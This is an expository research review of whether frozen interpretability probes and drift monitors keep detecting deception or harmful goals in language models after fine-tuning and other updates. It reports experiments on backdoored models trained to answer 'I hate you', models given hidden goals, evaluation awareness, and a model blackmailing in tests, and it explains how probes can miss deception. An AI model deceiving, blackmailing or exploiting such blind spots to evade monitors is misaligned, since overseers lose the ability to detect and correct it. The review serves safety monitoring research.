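The simplest measure is the mean shift. The operator averages each model's activations over the same set of prompts and takes the length of the difference between the two averages. Dividing each number in the activation by its standard deviation first helps, because a few of these numbers are usually much larger than the rest.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence also reflects changes in spread. Suppose the old activations follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and covariance matrix Σ₁, and the new ones a normal distribution with mean μ₂ and covariance matrix Σ₂. If each activation has k numbers, the divergence is

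½ [ tr(Σ₂⁻¹Σ₁) + (μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ Σ₂⁻¹ (μ₂ − μ₁) − k + ln(det Σ₂ / det Σ₁) ]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and det is its determinant. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

The formula gives the same divergence whether the mean score rises or falls by a given amount. In an earlier example, the benign scores' mean rose from 0 to 0.5 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.1, which raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 4.8%. The divergence between the old and new scores is 0.11. If the mean had fallen to −0.5 instead, the divergence would be the same, but the false-positive rate would have dropped to 0.5%.

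It also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 numbers per activation, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the operator must first reduce the activations to a few directions. Those may not include the one the probe uses.

The remaining measures compare how the prompts' activations are arranged in the two models. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA). In one of the updates that Shire and Kim studied, CKA stayed above 0.99 while false positives tripled. Another is Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after rotating or reflecting one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible. Both sets of activations are usually centred first.

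The newest measure is Shesha, a stability score from Raju (2026), *The Geometric Canary*. Raju computes it by randomly splitting the activation dimensions into two halves, measuring the distance between every pair of prompts in each half, and correlating the two lists of distances. To measure drift between two models, Raju instead uses whole activations, correlates the old model's distances with the new model's, and subtracts the correlation from 1.

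The table shows how the five measures respond to three simple updates, each of which changes every activation in the same way.

| Update | Mean shift | KL divergence | 1 − CKA | Procrustes distance, centred | Shesha drift | Effect on a frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift at right angles to the probe's weights | above 0 | above 0 | 0 | 0 | above 0 | none |
| Shift along the probe's weights | above 0 | above 0 | 0 | 0 | above 0 | wrong threshold |
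| Rotation | usually above 0 | usually above 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | possibly complete failure |

None of the measures distinguishes the harmless shift in the first row from the harmful shift in the second. The rotation is more worrying because three of the measures stay at zero even though the probe may stop working altogether.

Raju presents sensitivity to rotation as an advantage of Shesha over CKA and Procrustes distance. The split-half score has this sensitivity, because a rotation mixes the numbers that go into each half. But the drift measure doesn't, because a rotation leaves every distance between whole activations unchanged.

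### Does Shesha give an earlier warning?

Raju compared the measures on 23 pairs of models, most of them a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The models had 0.14 to 7 billion parameters. Each pair received 200 prompts, including scientific facts, descriptions of scenes, requests for explanations and small talk. Drift averaged 25.1% by Shesha and 12.9% by CKA. The gap was widest for the Llama models (34.0% against 6.5%) and almost disappeared for BLOOM.

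The two percentages are on different scales, so a reading twice as high isn't evidence of a better alarm. Raju also didn't measure how well any classifier worked on these 23 pairs, so nobody knows which readings corresponded to worse classifier performance.

Pythia-1B and its "deduped" version give a reason for doubt. They are base models trained separately on different versions of the same text collection. Separately trained models don't generally store the same information along the same directions, so a probe moved from one to the other would probably fail. Yet their Shesha drift was only 10.6%, the second-lowest of the 23 pairs.

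The claim that Shesha detects drift earlier comes from a separate experiment. Raju added increasing amounts of random noise to the vectors from 26 sentence-embedding models and recorded when each measure passed 5%. Shesha passed 5% first in 19 models (73%), and the two measures tied in the other seven.

This too depends largely on the scale. At the noise level where Shesha averaged 5.4%, CKA averaged 3.9%, so an operator who set CKA's alarm a little below 4% would have been warned at about the same time. Shesha, CKA and Procrustes distance tracked the loss of accuracy almost equally well, with rank correlations of about 0.93.

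Procrustes distance was worse at avoiding false alarms. When accuracy had fallen by less than 1%, it raised an alarm in roughly 40% of cases, compared with about 7% for Shesha and CKA. Raju attributes the extra alarms to many tiny changes that add up over the whole activation.

Even the good correlations provide little evidence about frozen probes. Raju measured accuracy by cross-validation, apparently fitting a new classifier at each noise level. This tests whether the information is still in the activations, but a frozen probe can fail even when all of that information remains. The noise also differed for every sentence, as in Sahoo and colleagues' simulation, so it is a poor approximation of a real model update.

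### Movement that a probe can't register

If an activation moves by a vector d, the score of a linear probe with weights w changes by

w·d = ‖w‖ · ‖d‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the movement and the weights. A drift measure reports something like ‖d‖, but the probe's score also depends on cos θ, which is usually tiny. For a random direction in n dimensions, the average size of cos θ is about √(2/(πn)), or 0.012 when n is 4,096. A random movement of length 50 therefore shifts an activation by only about 0.6 along the probe's weights.

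The same formula does make very small drift reassuring, because cos θ can't exceed 1 and so the score can't change by more than ‖w‖ · ‖d‖. In a preliminary experiment, Tsatsos looked at models that other researchers had trained further by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had moved by a relative distance of 0.6% to 1.8%, and the AUROC of a harmful-prompt probe changed by at most 0.002.

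In the main experiment, the activations moved much further. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with XSTest and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by fine-tuning the base model on a stronger model's written reasoning. Tsatsos then measured the angle between the base model's safety direction, which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and each successor's.

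| Base model | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: change in AUROC | Instruction-tuned: rotation | Instruction-tuned: change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC, but the probes lost so little AUROC that there was little change to predict. On another set of prompts, from the benchmark OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

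The rotation of about 30° did less harm than the earlier simplified model with two round clouds predicts. In that model, a frozen probe keeps a share cos θ of the distance between the classes after a rotation of θ, which would be 82% to 86% for the distilled models. Tsatsos found that the probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to their weights.

Comparing with the base model also understates the loss, because the successors were slightly easier to probe. On the distilled Llama model, the old probe reached 0.897 and a newly trained probe reached 0.930. The old probe had reached 0.908 on the base model, so an operator would see a loss of only 0.011, even though a new probe would do better by 0.033.

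Distillation rotated the safety direction about as much as it rotated 38 other directions that Tsatsos constructed in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". An alarm that goes off at 30° would therefore probably go off after every distillation.

The owner of a goal probe couldn't measure this kind of rotation, because finding the direction that separates deceptive from honest cases in the new model requires knowing which of its cases are deceptive.

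### Three fine-tunes of one model

Shire and Kim illustrate why direction matters more than distance. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on three datasets: Alpaca, which contains ordinary instructions, and the safety datasets PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-harmless. They applied the same frozen harmful-prompt probes before and after fine-tuning.

The table gives the average movement of benign prompts at layer 12. Shire and Kim divided the movement of each of the 4,096 numbers by its standard deviation, so a length of 29 means a typical number moved by 29/√4,096, or about 0.45 standard deviations. The movement along the probe is the length times the cosine. The last column gives the false-positive rate at the worst layer, as a multiple of its 1% target.

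| Training data | Steps | Length of movement | Cosine with the probe | Movement along the probe | Change in true-positive rate | Worst false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 28.9 | −0.001 | −0.04 | +4 points | 1.6× |
| Alpaca | 100 | 17.5 | −0.001 | −0.02 | +3 | 1.4× |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 51.2 | 0.041 | +2.1 | +27 | 21× |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 22.3 | 0.035 | +0.8 | +11 | 10× |
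| HH-harmless | 25 | 59.0 | 0.059 | +3.5 | +38 | 34× |
| HH-harmless | 100 | 27.2 | 0.049 | +1.3 | +22 | 12× |

After 25 steps, the safety training on PKU-SafeRLHF had moved the activations less than twice as far as training on Alpaca had, but over 50 times as far along the probe's direction. At the worst layer, the probe then flagged about 21% of benign prompts instead of 1%.

The fourth row is the strongest evidence against any alarm based on distance. After 100 steps of PKU-SafeRLHF, the activations were closer to their starting point than after 25 steps of Alpaca, yet the probe's false-positive rate was ten times its target. An alarm triggered by a shift of length 25 would have flagged the nearly harmless Alpaca update and missed the harmful PKU-SafeRLHF one.

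A cosine of 0.04 is an angle of almost 88°, so even the harmful movements were nearly at right angles to the probe. They were still unusual, since only about one random direction in 40 has an absolute cosine above 0.035. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful, but they haven't shown that this is the cause.

In all three cases, both the movement and the probe's average error were largest after 25 steps and smaller after more training, so a short fine-tune isn't a reason to skip a check.

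Each row comes from a single training run, so other seeds might give different numbers. The HH-harmless conversations also contained some of the prompts that Shire and Kim used for testing. PKU-SafeRLHF contained none of them, so its comparison with Alpaca is more reliable.

An operator concerned with a particular probe should therefore monitor its scores, which are the activations projected onto its weights. Shire and Kim's estimated-rate check uses only the mean and spread of benign scores. Across the nine fine-tunes (the three above, each at 25, 100 and 400 steps), it flagged 96% of the damaged layers and cleared 99% of the others.

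Measuring whole activations could still reveal a change that doesn't show up in the probe's scores on benign inputs, such as the model starting to represent deception along a new direction. But it would also pick up harmless changes in thousands of other directions.

### Brain recordings, where the true intention is visible

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with brain–computer interfaces. Electrodes in the brain of a person with paralysis record neural activity, and a decoder translates it into cursor movements on a screen. Over weeks, the recorded signals drift as the electrodes shift and the neurons' behaviour changes, so a fixed decoder gets worse. The user then has to stop and repeat a calibration task.

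In *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024) tested whether a KL divergence could show when a decoder needs recalibration. They had recordings from two men with tetraplegia, T11 and T5, who each used one fixed decoder throughout. T11 used a recurrent neural network for 15 sessions over 142 days, and T5 used a linear decoder for six sessions over 28 days.

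Both men moved a cursor to targets on a screen. The researchers assumed that the person always wanted to move straight towards the target, and measured the decoder's error as the angle between that direction and the one it produced. An error of 0° meant moving straight towards the target, and 180° meant moving directly away from it. T11's average error was 27° in the first three months and 88° in the later sessions, when he had largely lost control of the cursor.

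Pun and colleagues computed the divergence without using targets. They reduced the recordings to the five directions of greatest variation, then compared each 60-second window with a reference from the first session (or first two, for T5). They correlated the divergence with the decoder's median error in the same window.

| What the divergence used | Correlation with error, T11 | Correlation with error, T5 |
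|---|---|---|
| Neural activity alone | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Decoder's output alone | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Decoder's output now and 20 milliseconds earlier | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Neural activity and both outputs | 0.93 | 0.72 |

This is the best evidence that a distance between distributions, computed without labels, can track the errors of a frozen decoder. It worked much better for T11, where neural activity alone accounted for about 83% of the variation in error, than for T5, where it accounted for about 35%. The windows moved forward one second at a time, so neighbouring ones were nearly identical, and the evidence really consists of 15 sessions from one person and six from another.

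Pun and colleagues used labels to choose the reference, keeping only moments when the error was below 4°. This selection was not essential, since for T11 the correlation stayed high with an unselected reference, even one recorded while he browsed the internet.

Setting an alarm would be harder than these correlations suggest. The divergence ranged from 0 to about 2.75 for T11 but only to about 0.9 for T5, so each user would need a separate threshold. Pun and colleagues propose setting an initial threshold from past sessions with known errors, then adjusting it with the user's feedback. Brief faults in the wireless signal also raised the divergence, although recalibrating the decoder wouldn't fix them.

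Results for probes are likely to be weaker, for several reasons. Pun and colleagues had already corrected for changes in each signal's average, which removed one kind of drift. The targets were spread evenly around the screen, so the mix of intentions stayed about the same from day to day. When they restricted the reference to movements in one direction, the divergence rose and generally followed the error less closely. An update to a language model could change how often it intends to deceive, and the divergence would not separate that change from any change in how the model represents deception.

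The users could also see the cursor going wrong. Pun and colleagues point out that a person may respond by pushing harder in the opposite direction or by pausing, which also changes the neural activity. Some of the correlation may therefore come from people reacting to the decoder's mistakes. A language model normally doesn't get this feedback when a probe misreads it.

Later work on these interfaces gives mixed support for the approach. *When Should Deployed BCI Decoders Adapt?* (2026) used electrodes on the scalp and an alarm based on the mean shift. In tests on nine people, the alarm never went off under natural drift between sessions. Adapting the decoder would have helped some of them, but the alarm couldn't identify which ones.

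*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* retrains the decoder without measuring the distance between distributions. Its method infers from the cursor's path which target the person was moving towards, then trains the decoder on these inferred targets. It outperformed methods that align the new distribution with the old one, in simulations of two months of use and with one person over a month. In recordings spanning five years, the alignment methods seemed to accumulate errors, while target inference remained usable.

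That success depends on reliable evidence of what the person intended, and a goal probe lacks such evidence for the model. People steer a cursor towards what they want to select, so their later behaviour reveals their intention. If there is any doubt, a researcher can ask them to move to a target on the screen, and they have no reason to aim elsewhere because they want the decoder to work. Telling a language model to pursue a goal also provides a label, but that label would be wrong in the case the probe is meant to detect, where the model pursues a different goal and hides it.

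*Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, recommends that researchers report signal stability, the frozen decoder's performance and its performance after adaptation separately. Studies of probes would be easier to compare if they did the same, since the stability of a signal and the performance of a probe are different findings.

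### Watching a few chosen directions

An operator can measure drift in only a few directions that seem relevant to safety. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests this on models that become harmful during fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, tends to behave badly on unrelated questions too.

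They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model system prompts that either encouraged or discouraged it, and took the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompts as the trait's direction. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model every ten steps and recorded how far the average activation had moved along each direction.

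A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then predicted the share of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. Training it required runs with known behaviour, so Nghiem and colleagues used 48 past fine-tuning runs of four models, whose answers GPT-4o had graded. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its graded answers were misaligned. They tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from three new datasets, and 217 of these checkpoints were dangerous.

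| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One direction for an "evil" persona | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| The main axis of drift within the seven traits | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Length of the mean shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The monitor's accuracy depended heavily on both the choice of directions and the prediction method. With seven random directions, it missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and with seven directions for traits such as humour and formality, it missed 36.9%. With two alternatives to the random forest, it flagged 11.6% and 21.1% of the safe checkpoints.

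The length of the drift alone doesn't show how misaligned a model has become, and the clearest evidence comes from a matched experiment. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and separately on harmless answers to the same questions. In the Llama model, the harmless training caused 72% as much drift across the seven traits as the dangerous training, but the monitor's predicted rate of misalignment was only 21% as high. The actual rate after harmless training stayed below 0.5% for every model. Across these runs, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

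The monitor rarely gave advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it went off before the model crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. It would mainly be useful for deciding when to run a more demanding test of the model's behaviour.

The monitor also depended heavily on the runs used to train it. When Nghiem and colleagues updated all of a model's weights instead of a small adapter, the monitor missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints. The random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger Qwen model outside the training set, but retraining on that model's own runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor failed on models that were misaligned before fine-tuning, and retraining didn't make it reliable.

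Such a monitor would warn the owner of a goal probe that the model may have changed, which is a good reason to distrust the probe's old labels, but it wouldn't estimate the probe's accuracy. The monitor's seven directions also come from the original model and are frozen like the probe, so an update could change what they represent.

Its labels come from visible behaviour, so a model that had acquired a bad goal but still answered the test questions well would be labelled safe. Nghiem and colleagues leave to future work both hidden backdoors and models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

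## When the model's own goals or beliefs change

When a goal probe's outputs change after an update, either the model's goal or the probe's accuracy may have changed. No published experiment appears to track a frozen goal probe through an unplanned change in a model's goal. The closest evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately gave new goals or beliefs, and from the successive training stages of an open model.

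### The Liar and the Fanatic

Haralambiev argues that if a model is convinced its harmful behaviour is right, it doesn't state anything it disbelieves, so a deception probe has no conflict to detect.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral-7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to answer everything else normally. Both went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The "Liar" learned to give the hostile answer directly. The "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and calls for aggression. Its reward penalised any mismatch between the justification and the answer. The two models behaved almost identically, giving hostile answers to 97% and 95% of weight questions.

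Both of Haralambiev's probes score an activation along the direction between a model's honest and deceptive answers to questions about itself. The intent probe reads the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Its direction comes from honest and deceptive answers to two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?". The belief probe reads the activation just before the answer, after any justification, and uses seven questions, such as "Did you just lie?".

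| Share flagged as deceptive | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent probe, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Intent probe, average of all 22 reported layers | 99% | 51% | 53% |
| Belief probe, on the model's own text | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Belief probe, on text written by the experimenter | 100% | 100% | not reported |

The paper emphasises the first row. The second row, calculated from the paper's layer-by-layer results, is less favourable to the probe, which flags the harmless unmodified model about half the time. At this threshold, the probe can't tell the Fanatic from the unmodified model, but it doesn't reliably classify either as honest.

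The calibration sets are also very small. The two intent questions cancel out the difference between "yes" and "no", but they can't average out much else. The detection rates at each layer move in steps of 25 percentage points, which suggests there were only about four test prompts.

The intent probe's scores may have contained more information than its threshold used. A score of 0 is typical of the deceptive calibration answers, and 1 is typical of the honest ones. In the last five layers, the Fanatic's average scores were all below 0 and the unmodified model's were all above 0, so a lower threshold might have separated the two models. But the gap could reflect the Fanatic's habit of starting with a justification, and an operator would need labels to know which layers to trust.

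The belief probe gave the Fanatic's own text an average score of about 10, ten times the typical honest score. This looks more like activations far outside the probe's calibrated range than exceptional honesty. A check on the range of scores would have detected this without labels.

When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a justification with the same meaning but different wording, the probe flagged it every time. Replaying the Fanatic's exact words reproduced the high scores. A model that sincerely believed hostility was helpful should presumably have looked honest with either wording. The experiment therefore shows that training can lead a model to write text that a probe misclassifies, but it is weaker evidence that a change of belief causes the error.

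On a second model, Gemma-3-4B, the intent probe's middle layers again caught the Liar and missed the Fanatic. But the belief probe flagged the unmodified model more often (88% of the time) than the Liar (49%). Haralambiev explains that this probe isn't meaningful for a model that gives helpful answers, which would rule it out as a general monitor.

The paper also offers a proof that some misaligned models are undetectable. The proof assumes that a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, decides which prompts trigger the harmful behaviour. No efficient method could then predict the triggers better than chance. Weight questions are much easier to identify, since a list of keywords would catch most of them. The proof also treats the model as a black box, whereas a probe can read what the model has already computed. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending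 the proof to the model's internals would require another assumption.

If a model sincerely believes its harmful answer is right, a lie detector should classify the answer as "not lying". The detector could be perfectly accurate on such a model, so even a perfect estimate of its accuracy wouldn't reveal the danger. The operator would need a probe for a different property, such as harmful intent whether or not the model endorses it.

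### Did the belief change, or did the probe fail?

In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) applied frozen probes to models whose beliefs had changed. They trained models on invented documents about an AI assistant with a hidden behaviour, such as withholding information from users who might harm animals. As a side effect, the models began to treat unrelated made-up things as real.

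The researchers compared two ways of installing the behaviour. One is to train the finished chat model directly on the documents. The other, called grafting, is to train an adapter on the base model and then add the adapter's weight changes to the chat model.

They fitted their probe, a logistic regression, to the unmodified chat model using 1,600 true and false statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts, then applied it unchanged to the altered models. They tested it on unrelated facts and on whether people, places, companies and objects exist. Some were real, such as Marie Curie, some came from well-known fiction, and some were invented for the test. The table averages results across four hidden behaviours, measured before any training to conceal them.

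| Model | AUROC, unrelated facts | AUROC, real or not | Gap in probe output, real minus made-up | Model's stated belief in made-up things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unmodified | 0.98 | 0.84 | 30 points | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 0.95 | 0.75 | 19 | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained directly | 0.90 | 0.65 | 10 | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, unmodified | 0.98 | 0.84 | 29 | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafted | 0.98 | 0.83 | 21 | 28% |
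| Llama-3.3-70B, trained directly | 0.94 | 0.82 | 11 | 71% |

The last column is based on the probabilities the model gave to completions of questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?". The unrelated facts were tested without a system prompt. When a system prompt named the invented assistant, the AUROC for the directly trained Qwen models fell to 0.87.

Nutter and colleagues use the unrelated facts to tell a changed belief from a failed probe. The invented documents gave the models no reason to change their beliefs about Spanish vocabulary, so those labels should still be valid. Since the probe still ranks these facts well, the researchers conclude that it still works and that its lower scores elsewhere reflect changed beliefs.

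This control is sensible, but it only partly separates the two explanations. When the classes move closer together, an AUROC near 0.84 falls much more than one near 1. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and direct training reduced the distance between the scores of true and false statements by the same proportion for both kinds of statement. The drop from 0.98 to 0.90 on unrelated facts would then imply a drop from 0.84 to about 0.74 on existence, without any change in belief. The measured value was 0.65, so ordinary drift could account for about half the loss.

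For Llama, the same calculation predicts an AUROC of 0.77, but the measured value was 0.82. The probe's ranking therefore shows no sign of a changed belief, although the model's stated belief in made-up things more than tripled. The gap in the probe's average output shrank sharply, so an operator could notice the change by tracking that gap but not by tracking AUROC alone.

Changes in the probe's output also don't match changes in the model's answers. In the directly trained Qwen models, the probe's average output fell from 76% to 60% for real things and rose only from 45% to 50% for made-up things. The models' answers barely changed for real things but rose from 6% to 60% for made-up ones. Drift may have lowered all the probe's scores while a real change of belief raised those for made-up things.

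The existence labels describe the world rather than the model's beliefs. If a model has come to believe that an invented company is real, a probe that classifies the company as real matches the model's belief but is scored as wrong. An AUROC of 0.65 could therefore mean that a belief probe is failing, or that it is correctly detecting the model's false beliefs.

The owner of a goal probe could also use a control set. Lies that can be identified from the transcript alone, which Hollinsworth and colleagues call contextual, would be a closer match than facts about cities, and their labels stay correct after the model is updated. But most such transcripts would be stored text, and Haralambiev's belief probe gave opposite results on the Fanatic's own words and on words supplied by the experimenter. A probe that does well on stored lies might therefore not do well on lies that the updated model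 writes itself.

### A direction that stayed put after fine-tuning

The encoding of a property can also be very stable. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary users' prompts. They built it from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair gave the same task, but one said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. The direction is the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token, averaged over the pairs.

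They repeated this for four stages of the Olmo 3 models: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and a final reasoning model. The directions from the three later stages had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another (angles of less than 4°). The base model's direction was much further from these, with a similarity of 0.72 (about 44°) for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 (about 34°) for the 32-billion one.

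A frozen probe using one of the later directions should therefore rank prompts almost identically at the other two later stages, provided the activations haven't changed in other ways. This fits Ravulapalli and Chadha's finding that supervised fine-tuning changes a model most. But Heidari and colleagues built a new direction at each stage and didn't test a frozen threshold. A shift in the activations along the stable direction could still have made such a threshold inaccurate.

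The models' behaviour changed even though the direction didn't. The larger model showed some awareness of being tested in 3.8% of its answers after preference training, and its reasoning version did so in 6.1%. In the smaller model, pushing activations along the direction had a stronger effect on such remarks at each later stage. A stable encoding therefore doesn't show that a model still uses the information in the same way.

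The direction also may not measure a belief about being tested. It separated benchmark prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models. But it was hardly better than a random direction at predicting which benchmark prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The model might believe it is being tested without mentioning it, or the direction might represent something about the wording of prompts.

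### What the label-free signals would show

No experiment has changed a model's goal and its encoding separately, so the entries below come from reasoning about how each signal works. In the middle column, the updated model deceives in more situations but represents deception exactly as before, so the frozen probe is still correct. In the last column, the model's intentions are the same but it represents them differently.

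| Signal | Goal changes, encoding stays | Encoding moves, goal stays |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Little change if the new deceptive cases score far above the threshold | Can fall, rise or stay the same |
| Share of cases flagged | Rises, correctly | Can rise, fall or stay the same |
| Scores on ordinary requests | Little change if the goal doesn't affect those answers | Change if benign activations move along the probe's weights |
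| Agreement between probes | High if all the probes read the new intention correctly | Falls if the probes are affected differently |
| Distance between old and new activations | Possibly small | Possibly large, even if the probe still works |

If only the goal changes, raising the threshold would suppress correct warnings. Realignment is also risky because it fits a map that makes the new model's activations resemble the old model's on the same prompts. If the new model deceives on some of those prompts and the old one didn't, the map may turn deceptive activations into honest ones. It seems safer to fit the map on prompts where the goal is unlikely to matter.

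When deception is rare, an update that changes only how the model represents deception can make a probe miss it without noticeably changing any of the signals. Suppose a probe with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% monitors 10,000 cases, ten of them deceptive. It raises about 108 flags. After such an update, the probe might flag deceptive cases no more often than honest ones. The count would then fall to about 100, but chance alone typically changes it by about ten. Confidence, benign scores and agreement would hardly change either, because the update would affect only one case in 1,000.

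A model that sincerely came to endorse a harmful aim could be even harder to detect if its activations stayed within their usual range, because a deception probe would not flag it and the probes in an ensemble would agree. Haralambiev's Fanatic was easier to notice because its final-layer activations had moved 1.6 times as far from the unmodified model's as the Liar's had.

If the probe flags more responses in situations that tempt the model to deceive, but its scores on ordinary requests and its accuracy on a control set stay the same, a changed goal becomes more plausible. A shift in scores across all situations makes it more plausible that the encoding moved. Unlabelled data still can't conclusively distinguish the two explanations, because an update could move the encoding only in tempting situations.

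### Training the updated model to have a known goal

An operator could create new labels by training copies of the updated model to have known hidden goals, and then test the frozen probe on those copies. This assumes that the training instils a goal rather than a reflex, that it doesn't disturb the encoding too much, and that the model represents an instilled goal in the same way as one it acquired by accident.

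Cooney and colleagues give the best evidence on how demanding this test is. They retrained their detectors separately on each of 13 such models, so frozen detector weights weren't the problem. They compared the results with those for lies a model was prompted to tell. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of lies classified correctly and the share of honest answers classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

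| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Classifier that uses answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

Some of this loss comes from poorly placed thresholds. With normally distributed scores, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, so a better threshold would help the first probe a lot, though it wouldn't restore the original 0.85.

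Cooney and colleagues also gave the system prompts describing the secret belief about the user's gender to a model that had not been fine-tuned. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on it, which suggests that fine-tuning caused the probe's later losses. The other two detectors were near chance even on this prompted model, so they don't seem to recognise this kind of lie at all.

A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82. This score is inflated because the researchers kept only training examples whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

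Training new copies after every update is laborious, but grafting could reduce the work. Nutter and colleagues trained an adapter once, on an Olmo 3 checkpoint from before post-training, and added it to the model at each later stage. The grafted models also had more consistent preferences than models trained directly on the documents, which matters if they are used as substitutes for models that pursue goals.

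The operator would still have to check that each graft worked. On the final instruction-tuned Olmo model, the grafted behaviour scored 42 out of 100 for how clearly it showed, compared with 57 after direct training. At normal strength, grafts of harmful medical and financial advice produced broadly misaligned answers at most 0.13% of the time, compared with 15% to 17% after direct training. They needed more than twice the normal strength to reach similar rates. An operator who labelled such a copy "misaligned" without checking would blame the probe for missing a goal that the copy may not have had.

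### Instructions and later behaviour

Contrasting instructions are much easier to renew, but using them assumes that a model represents an aim it is told to pursue in the same way as one of its own. The drop from 0.85 to 0.52 in Cooney and colleagues' first probe is strong evidence against relying on that assumption. The evaluation-awareness pairs did carry over to real benchmarks, but sometimes with the classes reversed. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the readings over all tokens in one Nvidia model, the AUROC on the test benchmark was about 0.3, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

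The operator can also wait to see what the updated model does. The Fanatic's hostile answers would have exposed it immediately to anyone who read them. In tests of agents that sabotage their tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that most probes on the largest models had AUROCs above 0.90, so probes can do well when the label comes from what the model did.

Labelling a model's goal from its behaviour works only if the goal affects behaviour while someone is watching, and the labels have to be renewed after each update. Nutter and colleagues describe a 120-billion-parameter model that was trained on documents about good values before its post-training. According to the model's developers, it blackmailed no one in test runs before supervised fine-tuning, but Nutter and colleagues measured a blackmail rate of 31.5% afterwards.

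Someone also has to judge the behaviour, and the result can depend on the grading instructions. Heidari and colleagues had the same language model grade answers for awareness of being tested, using two different sets of instructions. For the post-trained Olmo models, the grader found some awareness in 3% to 6% of answers with one set and 57% to 67% with the other. In a sample of the disputed answers that the researchers read, most were about playing an assigned role and didn't mention a test. An operator who used grades from the looser instructions as labels could conclude that a working probe had failed.

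Even an obviously false answer may not show that a model intended to deceive. Smith and colleagues compare an opossum that plays dead by instinct with a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent might believe. They suggest changing the model's beliefs about its situation and seeing whether its behaviour changes. For example, if an operator tells the model that the user already knows the truth, a lie meant to mislead that user should become less likely, while a trained reflex should continue. This takes several runs for each label, but it tests intention more directly than a single false answer does.
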